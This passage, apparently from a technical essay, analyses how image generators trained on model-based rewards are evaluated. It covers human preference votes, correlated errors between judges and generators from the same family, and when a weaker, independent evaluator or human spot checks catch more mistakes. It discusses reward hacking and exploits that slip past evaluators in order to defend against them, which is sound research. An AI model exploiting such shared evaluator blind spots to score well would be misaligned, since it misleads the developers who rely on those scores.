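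Blind votes by people are stronger evidence. On the Arena leaderboard, where users choose between two pictures without knowing which models made them, FLUX.2-dev rose by 69 rating points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. Ideogram 4 rose by about 20 points, with a margin of error of 13 on the trained model's rating. These votes measure overall preference, so they do not isolate improvements in counting or negation.

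The rewards were less varied than they might appear, because the preference model, the checklist judge and the exploit detectors all use Qwen3.6-27B. Ideogram 4 encodes prompts with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the same family. FLUX.2-dev, which uses a Mistral encoder, improved more than Ideogram 4. However, Ideogram 4 started much higher and received a shorter version of the training, so the difference cannot be attributed to the shared family.

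The rubrics also have blind spots. No one audited the questions about requested content. Questions about unwanted content must be worded so that "yes" means the picture complies, so they tend to contain a negation. Elfatairy and colleagues found that judges answer negated questions less accurately. The vetoes cover only exploits that people have already noticed.

### When a weaker evaluator is the better choice

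Ba and colleagues trace reward hacking mainly to the use of one target score for every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. They argue that inaccurate reward models add to the risk. The four reward models they tested predicted human preferences with accuracies from 60.3% for CLIP to 88.5% for HP. They then used GPT-4o to detect signs of collapse during training and remove weak rewards that caused it. People preferred the resulting pictures in nearly 80% of comparisons, though this tested the whole method, not just the removal. Accuracy on preferences is also an imperfect guide here, since HPSv3 predicts preferences better than its base model but judges positions worse.

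The covariance formula shows when independence is worth a loss of accuracy. Suppose a generator errs on an average share g of its pictures. A related evaluator has an average miss rate m_R across prompts, and its misses have covariance C with the generator's errors. An unrelated evaluator has miss rate m_U and no covariance. The unrelated one lets fewer wrong pictures through if g·m_U is less than g·m_R + C, which means

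$$m_U < m_R + \frac{C}{g}$$

The table applies this to a related evaluator that misses 25% of errors on the average prompt. The covariance is in percentage points of all pictures.

| Generator's error rate | Covariance | Unrelated evaluator is better if it misses less than |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 28% | 2.0 | 32.1% |
| 28% | 6.3 | 47.5% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 45.0% |

Removing the same covariance justifies a larger loss of evaluator accuracy when the generator makes fewer errors. A covariance of two points is a small part of a 28% generator error rate but a fifth of a 10% one. Independent evaluators therefore become more valuable as generators improve, unless the covariance shrinks in proportion.

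A more independent evaluator can be so much less accurate that its independence doesn't compensate. CLIP shares no weights with Qwen-Image, whereas a Qwen judge is related to it. But CLIP did no better than guessing on WhatsUp, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.0%. Using CLIP instead of the Qwen judge to check spatial relations would avoid a possible shared error but would almost certainly fail. On negation, the labels from Elfatairy and colleagues imply miss rates of about 8% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 16% for VQAScore. An unrelated evaluator as accurate as VQAScore would be preferable only if the Qwen judge missed Qwen-Image's errors at more than about twice its overall miss rate.

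A weak evaluator can be far more useful as an addition than as a replacement. In the earlier example, the related evaluator wrongly accepted 13.3% of all pictures, and an unrelated one that missed half of all errors wrongly accepted 14.0%. If the developer requires approval from both, and their misses are independent within each group of prompts, the figure falls to 6.65%.

The second evaluator also rejects good pictures. If it rejects a fifth of the good pictures and the related evaluator accepts them all, the share of accepted pictures that are wrong still falls from 15.6% to 10.4%, but the developer has to generate more candidates to replace the rejected ones.

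Averaging scores has a similar threshold. Let the first evaluator's error have variance σ² and the second's τ², with correlation ρ. The plain average is more accurate than the first evaluator alone if

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2+2\rho\sigma\tau}{4} < \sigma^2$$

The second evaluator helps even if its error variance is almost three times the first one's when ρ = 0, but only up to about 1.7 times when ρ = 0.5. An object detector with noisy counts may therefore be a better addition to a VLM judge than a second, more accurate VLM.

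### Where human checks find the most errors

Human labels are most valuable for the kinds of pictures that the generator often gets wrong and the evaluator still accepts. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the related evaluator accepts 637 pictures of plain scenes, of which 7 are wrong, and 216 pictures involving counts or negations, of which 126 are wrong. A person checking the accepted pictures would find errors in 1% of the first group and 58% of the second, so checking a random sample of all pictures would waste most of the effort.

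The unrelated evaluator can help people decide which pictures to check first. If it rejects half of the 126 wrong pictures and a fifth of the 90 right ones, it disagrees with the related evaluator, which accepted all 216, on 81 pictures. About 78% of those are wrong. But the other 63 wrong pictures are among the 135 that both evaluators accept. People who checked only the disagreements would find just half of the errors the related evaluator missed, so they also need to check some pictures on which the evaluators agree.

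Checklist questions should be checked separately for faults, because Ban and colleagues generated 24 pictures each time they used a training prompt, and a faulty question would misjudge all of them in the same way. Reading all 208,000 questions is impractical, but a random sample of 500 would estimate a 5% fault rate to within about two percentage points. Separate samples of questions about counts, positions and exclusions would show whether the faults are concentrated in the skills that evaluators already handle worst.
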